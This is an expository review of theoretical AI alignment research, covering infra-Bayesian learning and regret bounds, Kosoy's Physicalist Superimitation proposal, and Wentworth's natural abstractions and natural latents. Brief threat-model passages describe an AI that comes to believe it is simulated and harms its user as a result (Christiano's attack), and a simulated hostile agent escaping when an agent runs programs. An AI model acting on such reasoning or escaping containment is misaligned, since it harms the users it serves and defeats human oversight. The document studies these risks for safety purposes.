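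Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome allows it to narrow the set. Its regret is at most

Õ(R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C)

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The number of rounds |
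| D_Z | The dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses |
| D_W | The number of independent linear conditions a hypothesis puts on the expected outcome |
| S | A generalised sine of the angle between the flat slice and the boundary of the outcome set; it is close to 0 when the slice barely grazes the boundary |
| R | The size of the largest hypothesis in a suitable norm; it is large when the conditions react much more strongly to some changes than to others |
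| C | The difference between the highest and lowest possible reward |

A better bound holds when the problem has a positive gap g. Consider a wrong hypothesis that promises at least as much as the true one but recommends a worse arm. The gap is the smallest distance, over all such cases, between the expected outcomes that the two hypotheses permit for that arm. Regret then grows only logarithmically with N:

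Õ(R² · S⁻² · D_W^(5/3) · D_Z⁴ · g⁻¹ · ln N + D_Z² · C)

Kosoy also proved lower bounds showing that D_Z, S and R must all appear in some form. Whether D_W is needed is unknown.

### From bandits to reinforcement learning

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to problems in which one "action" can be a whole policy for an episode, and the "outcome" is everything that happens during that episode. This covers episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent passes through a series of states and then starts again.

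Their main quantity is the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε). Roughly, it measures how much regret the agent still risks on hypotheses that its actions can't distinguish from its current predictions, with ε setting how close counts as indistinguishable. Over T rounds, their algorithm has

Regret(T) ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, α limits how much they overestimate reward in total, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. When hypotheses are sets, unlike in ordinary learning, accurate predictions can still overestimate reward by a lot. If the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 fits it perfectly, even if the arm keeps giving 0.8.

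To control both errors, Appel and Kosoy built a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the market's predictions conflict with it, and an extra pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can profit indefinitely, so neither error can keep growing quickly. For M hypotheses, β is at most ln(2M/δ), close to the Bayesian ln M for equal priors. Appel and Kosoy name MIRI's work on logical induction among their inspirations.

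A lower bound shows that no algorithm can keep regret below a power of T with exponent less than 1 if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good enough predictions are possible, the paper's algorithm can keep regret that low.

For Kosoy's linear bandits, the new method improves the dependence on dimension from D_Z² to D_Z. For reinforcement learning with n states, k actions and episodes of L steps, the regret over T episodes is

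Õ(L · √(n³kT))

The best earlier bound was Õ(L² · (nkT²)^(1/3)), but it allowed larger rewards, which accounts for one factor of L. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds n⁷k, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. The improvement therefore matters for the theory of how regret grows, but it may not matter in practice. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

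### Predictions without probabilities

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler kind of partial knowledge. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for each case, without probabilities, and the learner also predicts a set. Suppose the learner is predicting the next character of a Python file. If the file starts with "2=", the next character must be "=", but several characters can follow "2==".

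If the true hypothesis permits the set h*(x), the learner predicts α and the observed label is y, then the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake when it leaves out the observed label. It makes an underconfidence mistake, which it may never detect, when it includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out.

Kosoy proved that, for a finite set of labels, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to N. Ordinary online learning has only the constant and proportional cases.

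A version of one of Kosoy's examples shows where √N comes from. Suppose the labels 0 and 1 are both possible at every position except one, where only 1 can occur, and the learner doesn't know which position this is. Predicting {0, 1} there is a mistake, but the learner can't detect it by seeing 1s. To find out, it has to predict {1} and risk seeing a 0. If the number of positions is unlimited, the learner can predict {0, 1} the first m times it sees a position and {1} afterwards, until a 0 appears. It then makes at most m mistakes at the special position and about N/m elsewhere. Setting m = √N makes both terms about √N.

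With only n positions, the number of mistakes is bounded, but an adversary can force n − 1 of them. Kosoy's "ambiguous Littlestone dimension" gives this number exactly, as the most mistakes an adversary can guarantee by choosing cases and labels according to a branching plan. For 1,000 hypotheses it can be as high as 999, whereas the ordinary Littlestone dimension is always below 10. Allowing partial hypotheses can therefore make learning much slower. The results still assume that the class contains a true hypothesis, though that hypothesis can be incomplete as long as everything it claims is true.

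### What is new compared with older theories

The maximin rule and credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Isaac Levi introduced credal sets to represent belief, Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. Engineers who use robust control also plan for the worst case within a range of models.

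The main addition is a theory of how to learn which set applies. Appel and Kosoy explain that most research on robust reinforcement learning starts with a model the agent can practise on, such as a simulation, and guards against every environment within some distance of that model. This approach requires a good simulation. Their learner has to find out from the real environment what it can rely on, and its credal sets don't have to surround a known model.

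Infra-Bayesianism also has its own way to update on evidence. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Bet F pays 1 if the ball drawn is red or yellow, and bet G pays 1 if it is black or yellow. F guarantees an expected payoff of only 1/3, because there might be no yellow balls. G guarantees 2/3, so the maximin agent chooses G.

Someone then tells the agent that the ball is not yellow. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set, the worst case for F is still 1/3, but the worst case for G falls to 0, since there may be no black balls. The agent now wants to switch to F, even though it could foresee this possibility when it preferred G.

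*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Ahamed, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes how an infra-Bayesian agent avoids this. The agent stores each possibility as a weighted probability distribution plus a number called the offset. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds the expected reward from that branch to the offset. With b black balls, G is worth b/90 on the remaining branch plus (60 − b)/90 in the offset, which is 2/3 for every b. F is worth 30/90 plus (60 − b)/90, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore keeps G.

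The regret theorems above use plain credal sets and don't need the offset. They are much closer to standard bandit theory than the name infra-Bayesianism might suggest, which should make them easier for other learning theorists to check and use.

### A first implementation and the cost of caution

Ahamed and colleagues also built what they present as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it a single ordinary probability model, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

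They then tested it on two arms with unpredictable payoff probabilities, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second arm, which guarantees a payoff probability of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on extreme combinations of the two probabilities, and some chose the first arm. But Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led to the second arm. The test shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, and gives little reason to think that sensible Bayesians do worse than the infra-Bayesian agent.

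Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which the environment reacts to the agent's policy. A transparent box contains 1, and an opaque box contains 10 if a predictor expects the agent to leave the transparent box behind. If the agent does so with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is a, the expected reward is

10 · [p(2a − 1) + 1 − a] + (1 − p)

This increases with p when a is above 0.55, and the agent switched policy at that threshold. The agent knew the rewards and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

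The "trap bandit" is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and planned for the worse case. Ahamed and colleagues measured regret against the best policy for someone who knew the true world, a stricter standard than the maximin benchmark.

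| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. With the wrong prior, a Bayesian agent that explored by Thompson sampling (acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior) did almost as badly, with a median regret of 595.2.

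In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. This illustrates the usual objection to worst-case choice, that the agent gives up too much when the worst doesn't happen. The rule becomes useless if the credal set includes a possibility in which every action ends in the same disaster, because all actions then have the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

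Appel and Kosoy's framework answers part of this objection, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the agent choosing between arms A and B considers two hypotheses, one that A pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and another that it pays with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. If the probability never falls below 0.8, both hypotheses are true. An agent with low regret on both has to earn nearly 0.8 a round, so it can't stay with B. The agent in the interval test of Ahamed and colleagues had only one wide hypothesis, and it would have ignored the first arm however well that arm paid.

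This answer works for repeated decisions when the class contains a narrower hypothesis that is true, but it doesn't help much with a single decision. It also makes the agent less cautious than it first appears, because IUCB evaluates each hypothesis by its worst case and then chooses the one with the highest worst-case reward. In a problem like the trap bandit, such a learner might well try the dangerous arm to find out whether the world is safe. The regret theorems still hold because rewards are bounded and every round or episode starts afresh. An AI system that could do irreversible harm wouldn't have that protection, so for safety, too much boldness may be a more serious worry than too much caution.

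### How much computation it takes

A regret bound limits how many rounds an agent needs, but not how long it computes between them. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a version of the linear bandit problem in which a learner gets a regret of Õ(√T) over T rounds and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of T and of the size of the problem's description. The arms and the outcomes must each form a ball, and the reward and the conditions on expected outcomes must be linear.

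The learner combines each arm x and outcome y into one point, (1, x, y). Under the true hypothesis, the points for all permitted expected outcomes lie in a flat subspace, which the learner approximates with an ellipsoid. It plays one arm for a block of rounds to average out the noise, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log T enlargements.

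With blocks of fixed length n, the regret is roughly n + T/√n, which is at best about T^(2/3). To reduce the regret to √T, the learner penalizes each outcome for being far from what it has already learned, and ends a block once the total penalty is large enough. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved the T^(2/3) bound themselves. They report that GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved it to √T. This is an example of a language model helping with theoretical alignment research, although people had already chosen the framework and the question.

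Small changes to the problem make it intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, an efficient learner could be used to solve MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. MAX-CUT is NP-complete, so computer scientists doubt that any efficient algorithm exists. This is awkward because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The problem also becomes hard if the arms form a general polytope, or if the conditions on outcomes depend trilinearly on the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis.

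In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. An efficient learner for richer environments will therefore need hypotheses with special structure, and nobody yet knows what that structure should be.

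## From learning theory to an alignment method

The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents hold even if the agent has a bad goal. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for giving an AI the right goal is Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), which she earlier called PreDCA. It describes an AI that works out what its user wants and then pursues it more capably than the user could.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy described PSI as still informal. She also thought the case for a mathematical theory of agents was much stronger than the case for PSI, because people could use the theory to analyse other proposals, such as debate between AI systems.

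### How Physicalist Superimitation works

The AI starts with many hypotheses about the universe. In the simplest version, the specification has four steps:

1. Under each hypothesis, find all the agents in the universe.
2. Pick out the agent that is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, scoring each hypothesis by the utility function of its own user.

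This defines what the AI should optimise without giving a way to compute it. Kosoy hopes a practical algorithm will approximate it, but nobody has one yet.

Finding the agents takes two pieces of theory. The first is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents as a formal version of the view that things exist if particular computations run somewhere in the universe. A universe has computed 7 × 9 if its physical history is consistent only with the answer 63. For example, if somebody has worked out the product on a calculator, a different answer would have put different digits on the screen. If the history would have been the same had the answer been 42, nothing in that universe has computed 7 × 9. On this view, a person is a very long computation that determines how a particular brain responds to its inputs.

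Most computations aren't agents, so Kosoy also needs a measure of agency. It has to rule out the trick of crediting a system with the goal of doing exactly what it does. One tentative version for a policy π is

A(π) = max over U, ζ of [K(π′) − K(U, ζ)]

where U is a utility function, ζ is a prior, and π′ is the simplest policy that does at least as well as π by that goal and prior. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something.

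Suppose the delivery robot's policy takes 5,000 bits to describe. The goal of delivering parcels quickly, together with a sensible prior, takes 800 bits, and no policy shorter than 4,500 bits delivers them as quickly, so this interpretation scores 3,700. The goal of doing exactly what the robot does takes about 5,000 bits because it has to contain the whole policy, so it scores about 0. The goal of staying upright is short, but so is the policy of never moving, which achieves it, so this interpretation also scores close to 0. Delivering parcels quickly scores highest, so the measure attributes that goal to the robot.

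No program can compute K in general, and Kosoy expects to need a more practical replacement. It is also unclear how well behaviour determines a goal. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must be equivalent in a certain sense. She later noted that the conjecture was false as stated, though another version might be true.

A further difficulty is that people are far from ideal agents. The inference of an agent's goal becomes exact only as the agent approaches perfection, when the AI has nothing left to improve. For anyone less than perfect, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy's preferred remedy is to give the AI much more computing power than the person has.

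Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with the user so that it can identify them. The user reads the AI's output on a terminal, and the AI watches the user through a camera. This creates a short causal loop that the AI shares with nobody else. The AI then infers the goals the user had before the AI could influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. Because the user is a computation, the AI can also consider how they would act in situations that never came up. In her interview with Petillo, she added that this would include private thoughts as well as visible behaviour.

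The plan requires that the room contain no other agents. Kosoy warns of "the AI version of 'The Fly'" if another agent is present or the threshold for agency is wrong. She leaves the extension from one user to a group as an exercise for the reader, which is a large gap in a plan for protecting humanity. She speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among people by itself.

### The theorem that would have to hold

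Kosoy's criterion is that an AI is aligned if it approximately maximises

E_β[U]

where U is the user's utility function and β stands for the user's beliefs. It may seem odd to use the user's beliefs when the AI will know more. But the AI only starts from them, and it then updates on evidence that the user doesn't have.

An AI with the right U can still fail if its beliefs diverge from the user's. Kosoy's main example is an attack that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described, in which an AI comes to believe it is in a simulation. If the AI is very influential, someone has a motive to simulate its point of view and reward it for doing what they want. The AI may therefore find this hypothesis credible, while its much less influential user finds it absurd. The AI could then do something disastrous for the user while sincerely pursuing the user's goals.

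PSI's protection against this depends on what Kosoy calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which holds that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will arrive at similar beliefs. Suppose Alice is the influential AI and Bob is her user, whom she observes closely. Anyone who simulates what Alice sees also has to simulate Bob. A physicalist agent considers a simulated Bob as much Bob as any other, so Bob should take the hypothesis as seriously as Alice does.

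The simulators might succeed with a crude copy of Bob that the real Bob wouldn't recognise as himself. Kosoy answers that the agent detector could accept crude copies too. A deeper limitation is that the conjecture only covers agreement between Alice and Bob. Both could be wrong about whether they live in a simulation, and Alice would still count as aligned.

Nobody can prove the conjecture yet because it has no exact statement. Kosoy notes that infra-Bayesian physicalism lacks a proper rule for updating, so an agent's beliefs after seeing evidence are not well defined in general.

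The conjecture would also help only if people are physicalist agents, or close to it, and the original theory made that hard to accept. Under its "monotonicity principle", an agent could not count the running of any computation as bad. But if people are computations, so is their suffering, and most of us would rather it didn't run. Kosoy published the theory in 2021, and about a year later, in a review of her own *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, she called this the strongest objection and said that every solution she knew meant biting "a strange philosophical bullet".

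*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing how beliefs about physics translate into beliefs about which computations run, and proves that the new translation always gives a valid set of beliefs. The principle was probably the framework's biggest known problem, but removing it doesn't prove any part of the agreement conjecture.

### Compositional learning and deep learning

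PSI also needs a learning algorithm that a computer can run. A world of 100 objects, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰ states in total, and general-purpose learners need more data and time as the number of states grows. But if the objects don't affect one another, a learner can study them separately and deal with only 100 × 10 = 1,000 states.

With compositional learning theory, Kosoy is trying to exploit structure of this kind. She is looking for what she calls a frugal universal prior, which should be rich enough to describe the real world, give more weight to simpler hypotheses, and let a computer learn and plan in a reasonable time.

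One candidate builds hypotheses out of parts that don't interact and processes that run on different timescales. Kosoy reports that an agent that already knows the right hypothesis can compute the best policy in polynomial time. Bounds on how fast an agent could learn the hypothesis had not yet been found. In a later note under the agenda, apparently from late 2024, she wrote that the search for a suitable language was "still very much open". She counted her work on ambiguous online learning as a preliminary result.

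Her claims about deep learning come from the same idea. Theorists have shown that learning can be infeasible for some data even when a network could represent the right answer. Yet networks do learn from text, sound and images. Kosoy told Petillo that the world must therefore have some general property that makes it learnable, and guessed that this property has to do with the world being made of parts. She also thinks it plausible that transformers, the networks behind most language models, already learn with something like the frugal universal prior.

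In her funding application, Kosoy says that compositional learning theory may explain why networks generalise, or else lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees. Either would matter for safety. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. So far, compositional learning theory has produced neither the explanation nor the algorithms. The result about planning applies to an idealised language and does not show that transformers use that language.

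In the earlier years of the agenda, Kosoy wrote in a forum comment that there would be a "pretty good theory" of deep learning "in a decade, more likely than not". In the December 2023 interview, she said that researchers were "not close yet" to a full answer, but she still hoped that they would find one and that she could combine it with her own theory. She gave no new date, so it is unclear whether she had revised the forecast or only sounded more cautious. She was not working on such a theory much herself, partly because many academics already were and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable.

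Other people have since disagreed about how that work is going. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* discusses a paper whose thesis is that a physics-like scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. *Quick Paper Review* explains that one of the paper's five lines of evidence is exactly solvable toy networks, most of them linear. In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a critic called for more theoretical research but didn't expect classical learning theory to work.

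*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* gives more credit to one tradition, whose predictions experiments have confirmed. It gives no more credit to older bounds based on the range of functions a network can represent. Networks can memorise random labels, so that range is too wide to explain why they do well on real data. Kosoy's approach might avoid this problem because it looks for part of the explanation in the structure of the world.

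### Metacognitive agents

The regret theorems don't cover irreversible transitions, which Kosoy calls traps. When traps are possible, even approximating a Bayesian agent's best policy is NP-hard, including when the agent considers only a few simple hypotheses.

She proposes to get around this with the metacognitive agent. Besides its ordinary senses and actions, this agent has an internal channel through which it can run programs and see their outputs. It can then hold beliefs about computations it hasn't done and improve those beliefs by trial and error.

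Suppose the delivery robot believes that the world behaves like a certain long program but doesn't know what the program predicts for an icy bridge. It can't safely find out by driving onto the ice, but it can run parts of the program, or simpler programs that resemble it, where a wrong guess usually wastes only time. If the robot survives long enough to learn the relevant facts about computations, its decisions should approach those of an ideal Bayesian planner.

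Logical inductors also assign probabilities to facts that nobody has computed, but they learn from theorems that arrive in a fixed order, and there is no useful bound on how long they take to learn. A metacognitive agent would instead choose which programs to run according to its goals, and it might use what it learned to improve how it learns. In PSI, running programs would also give the AI its advantage over the user, since it could run far more of them.

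Running a program can cause harm. Kosoy mentions code that exploits a hardware flaw and a simulated hostile agent that escapes. She suggests slightly randomising the code the agent runs, but she has no proof that this would be enough. Work on metacognitive agents was still at an early stage when *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) listed them as a possible topic for trainees. A typical project was to explain an existing idea in more detail than anyone had before.

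### Kosoy's case for theory, and a reply from practice

In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy mainly argues that people can't extrapolate reliably from experiments without a theory. They may measure a trend in today's systems and miss a sudden change later, or developers may switch to algorithms that behave differently. She compares this with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. With only a correlation, people could argue forever about the cause. She says trial and error may fix today's chatbots but is no use against a failure that kills everyone.

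She also argues that algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them without waiting for data. But what a network learns depends on the world as well as the algorithm, and Kosoy accepts that assumptions about the world need empirical support. One such assumption is that the world has the property that makes it learnable. This seems to give experiments a larger role than she does. She favours having both theorists and experimenters, but thinks theorists are the ones in short supply. In 2023 she had plans for an experimental group but had not yet started it.

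She sees several ways to apply the theory to real systems. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it to design new algorithms. Failing that, engineers could work by analogy, as they did with deep Q-learning, which is modelled on a simpler algorithm that mathematicians understand. Analogy requires the least new theory, but a proof about the simple algorithm wouldn't cover the one people deploy.

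In the spring of 2025, a forum commenter predicted that infra-Bayesianism would contribute little more than analogies. The commenter argued that an infra-Bayesian system could compete with language models only if it were itself a language model, with its agentic fine-tuning changed to make it generalise more cautiously. The change might be to the loss function, the optimiser or the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model act as an agent. The commenter thought that pretraining already produced a strong predictor, and doubted that theorems about worlds without traps would help with safety. Few of the mathematical results would carry over, in the commenter's view, though a general pessimism about uncertainty might. The commenter didn't intend this as a criticism of the theory and agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous account of agency.

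Kosoy replied that she didn't usually see a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI. PSI was still her best guess, and she wanted a theory of agents before judging which methods were promising. She declined to discuss rough implementations in public because she thought the information could be dangerous. The commenter accepted that but pointed out that it limited how far the conversation could go. Her caution may be justified, but it leaves outsiders unable to assess whether the theory could improve existing systems. Another participant suggested networks that learn an explicit model of the world and plan with it, which might be easier to inspect, but called the idea "super speculative".

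Part of the disagreement was about time. The commenter was considering a scenario in which the work had to be finished in about two years. Kosoy doubted that any method could achieve much by then, but thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. If she is wrong about the time remaining, most of the plan will come too late. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested that automated researchers might solve the problems she has set out. Another was more inclined to back agendas that rely on automated research from the start.

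### Results that would connect the agenda to real systems

Compositional learning theory is the easiest part to test. If it explains why networks generalise, it should let researchers predict, before training, which of two equally large data sets a transformer will learn from fewer examples. It should also let them predict some of the unfamiliar inputs on which the trained model will fail. A new algorithm with a proven guarantee would be stronger evidence if it matched a transformer that uses similar compute on ordinary language tasks.

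Researchers could test the agency measure on small networks. One team could train agents to pursue goals that it keeps secret, and another could infer those goals by applying a computable version of the measure to the agents' behaviour. If the measure works, the inferred goals should predict what the agents do in new environments, including after further training.

Success in these tests wouldn't show that PSI is safe. To show that, Kosoy plans to start with a toy model and prove that it satisfies her criterion, first allowing it unrealistic amounts of computing power and later requiring it to run in polynomial time. Even her "semi-realistic" stage may only mean a model that people could implement if all other AI progress stopped and they had 100 years.

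## Natural abstractions: whether different minds form the same concepts

Vanessa Kosoy's plan has an AI infer what its user wants. John Wentworth hopes that a capable AI will already contain the concepts people would use to describe what they want, so researchers would only have to find them. His hope depends on his natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world makes some concepts so useful that very different minds form them.

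### The claims in the hypothesis

An abstraction here is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what helps with prediction. The hypothesis combines three claims:

- Most physical systems have low-dimensional summaries, meaning ones that consist of few numbers, and these contain nearly everything relevant to what happens far away.
- A wide variety of minds learn to use the same summaries.
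- Ordinary human concepts, such as trees and cars, are among them.

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a closed box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer soon loses track of where each molecule is going. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box stay the same. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth argues that after a short time these few numbers summarise everything anyone can use to predict the gas. This would be true even for a superintelligence, because it too would have some uncertainty about the starting state.

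Something similar may hold for things more complicated than a gas. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It can ignore how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise wipes out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. An animal or machine with quite different goals could ignore the hairs for the same reason.

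The mouse and the machine may still have different concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner split Wentworth's claims into smaller ones and showed what else his hypothesis requires. A turning gear, for example, has a speed and a temperature. One mind could track these two quantities separately, another could track the speed plus 0.3 times the temperature, and a third could use 0.31 instead. If all such mixtures were equally good, minds could differ in endless small ways. The hypothesis therefore requires the useful summaries to be roughly discrete, with clear gaps between them. It also requires that any general mind can learn a concept it lacks, much as someone who has never seen snow can learn what it is from a few examples.

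### Finding a concept and pointing a search at it

Wentworth calls the last step of his plan "Retarget the Search". It would work if a trained AI contained both a general search procedure, which looks for ways to achieve any goal it is given, and a representation of some human concept that would make a good goal. Researchers would then find both and make the concept the target of the search. This would solve the diamond problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised in 2014, since the AI's model of the world would contain something recognisable as diamonds.

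Wentworth does not expect ordinary training to do this by itself. In an earlier version of the plan, he gave roughly a 10% chance that an AI would learn human concepts and that developers could then get it to pursue the right ones just by rewarding good behaviour. He did expect the AI to learn human concepts.

Commenters on the 2025 update doubted that the search could be retargeted even with a good theory of concepts. One thought that concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI would have less use for them. Another argued that a mind has no single place where its goal is written down. The commenter imagined editing a person on a desert island so that they spend the next 50 years on one problem in number theory. The person would eventually ask why they were doing this, and removing their ability to ask would probably also damage the open-ended thinking they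 need to solve the problem.

A defender of retargeting replied that people can easily plan for a goal they don't have, and that these plans aren't much worse than plans for their own goals. The skeptic accepted that an edit might work for ten minutes but not for decades. Language models seem to support the defender over short periods, since they take on whatever task a user gives them. But retargeting needs the new goal to last while the AI learns and changes, which is much harder to show.

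Shared concepts would be useful even if retargeting failed, because researchers could more easily tell what a network is doing if its internal representations matched things people have words for. If the hypothesis is false, they may have to put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that this makes it important to find out how far the hypothesis is true.

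### Natural latents

The mathematics has developed a lot since Wentworth began. Its most complete part is the theory of natural latents, which he and David Lorell set out in 2025. In this theory, the two agents with matching predictions are Alice and Bob, and their observations come in two sets, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers.

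A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either set of observations is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature nearly meets both conditions for two well-separated parts of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either part, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in one part provide no further information about those in the other.

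The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice can compute her latent from either one alone, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's, which is why naturalness is sufficient.

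For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂, which gives the redundancy condition.

Real systems rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the approximate version is the useful one. Let H(A | B) be the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known, and let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. A standard inequality from information theory then gives

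H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂)

where Λ_A is Alice's latent and Λ_B is Bob's. If the conditions fail by a few hundredths of a bit, so does the translation.

If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information and differ only in how they label it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest applications beyond AI. For example, a scientist who wants a concept to survive the next change of theory could check whether it is natural over the relevant observations.

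But the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Alice and Bob have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂. A natural latent also has to exist, and for many systems none does. The theorem concerns what Alice can guarantee if she uses a natural latent, and does not show whether a trained network would use one.

### Two batches of coin flips

A coin of unknown bias shows how the conditions work in practice. Someone flips it 1,000 times, writes down the results, and flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. If the coin is close to fair, the share of heads in one batch gives the bias with a standard error of

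√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

Either batch therefore gives nearly the same estimate, which suggests that the bias is roughly redundant as well.

The strict definition of redundancy is hard to satisfy, however, because the bias is a real number and no finite number of flips determines it exactly. If the bias is rounded to the nearest 0.1, either batch usually gives the right value, but the batches are no longer independent given the rounded value. Suppose we know only that the bias is between 0.45 and 0.55. A first batch with 54% heads suggests that the bias is near the top of this range, so we should expect more heads than tails in the second batch too. Finer rounding makes the batches nearly independent, but then one batch no longer determines the rounded value.

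Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by using two different variables. The bias is the mediator, and the redundant variable is the median of a batch, meaning the side that came up more often. The second batch almost always has the same median as the first unless the coin is very close to fair. In an earlier version of the paper from March 2025, they calculated that, averaged over all possible biases, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. The inequality above then implies that knowing the bias also leaves at most 0.058 bits, and the true figure is about 0.04.

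The March version had a weaker redundancy condition, which required only that dropping any one set of observations should lose no information about the latent. Under this condition, Wentworth and Lorell expected the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent for two batches of 500 rolls. The batches do give similar estimates, but a concept can be easy to recover from either half of the data and still miss the formal condition by a noticeable amount, measured in bits. With the coin, a second batch reduces the error from about 0.016 to about 0.011, which adds half a bit of information however long the batches are. A die has five free probabilities instead of one, so the second batch adds about 2.5 bits.

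### What the 2023 critics said, and what has changed

Wentworth's work received two long reviews in March 2023, before any of these theorems about natural latents. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the more systematic one. Nate Soares, who had made MIRI's case for deconfusion, wrote a shorter one after questioning Wentworth for much of a 36-hour journey. Soares was disappointed, which is more telling because he had independently hoped for a theory of this kind.

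The central result at the time was the Telephone Theorem. When a message passes through a long chain of people, noise eventually destroys everything except what each person passes on perfectly. If each person misreports a yes-or-no answer 10% of the time, the tenth report is right only about 55% of the time. Wentworth concluded that information that is still relevant far away must be almost perfectly conserved, like the energy of a gas.

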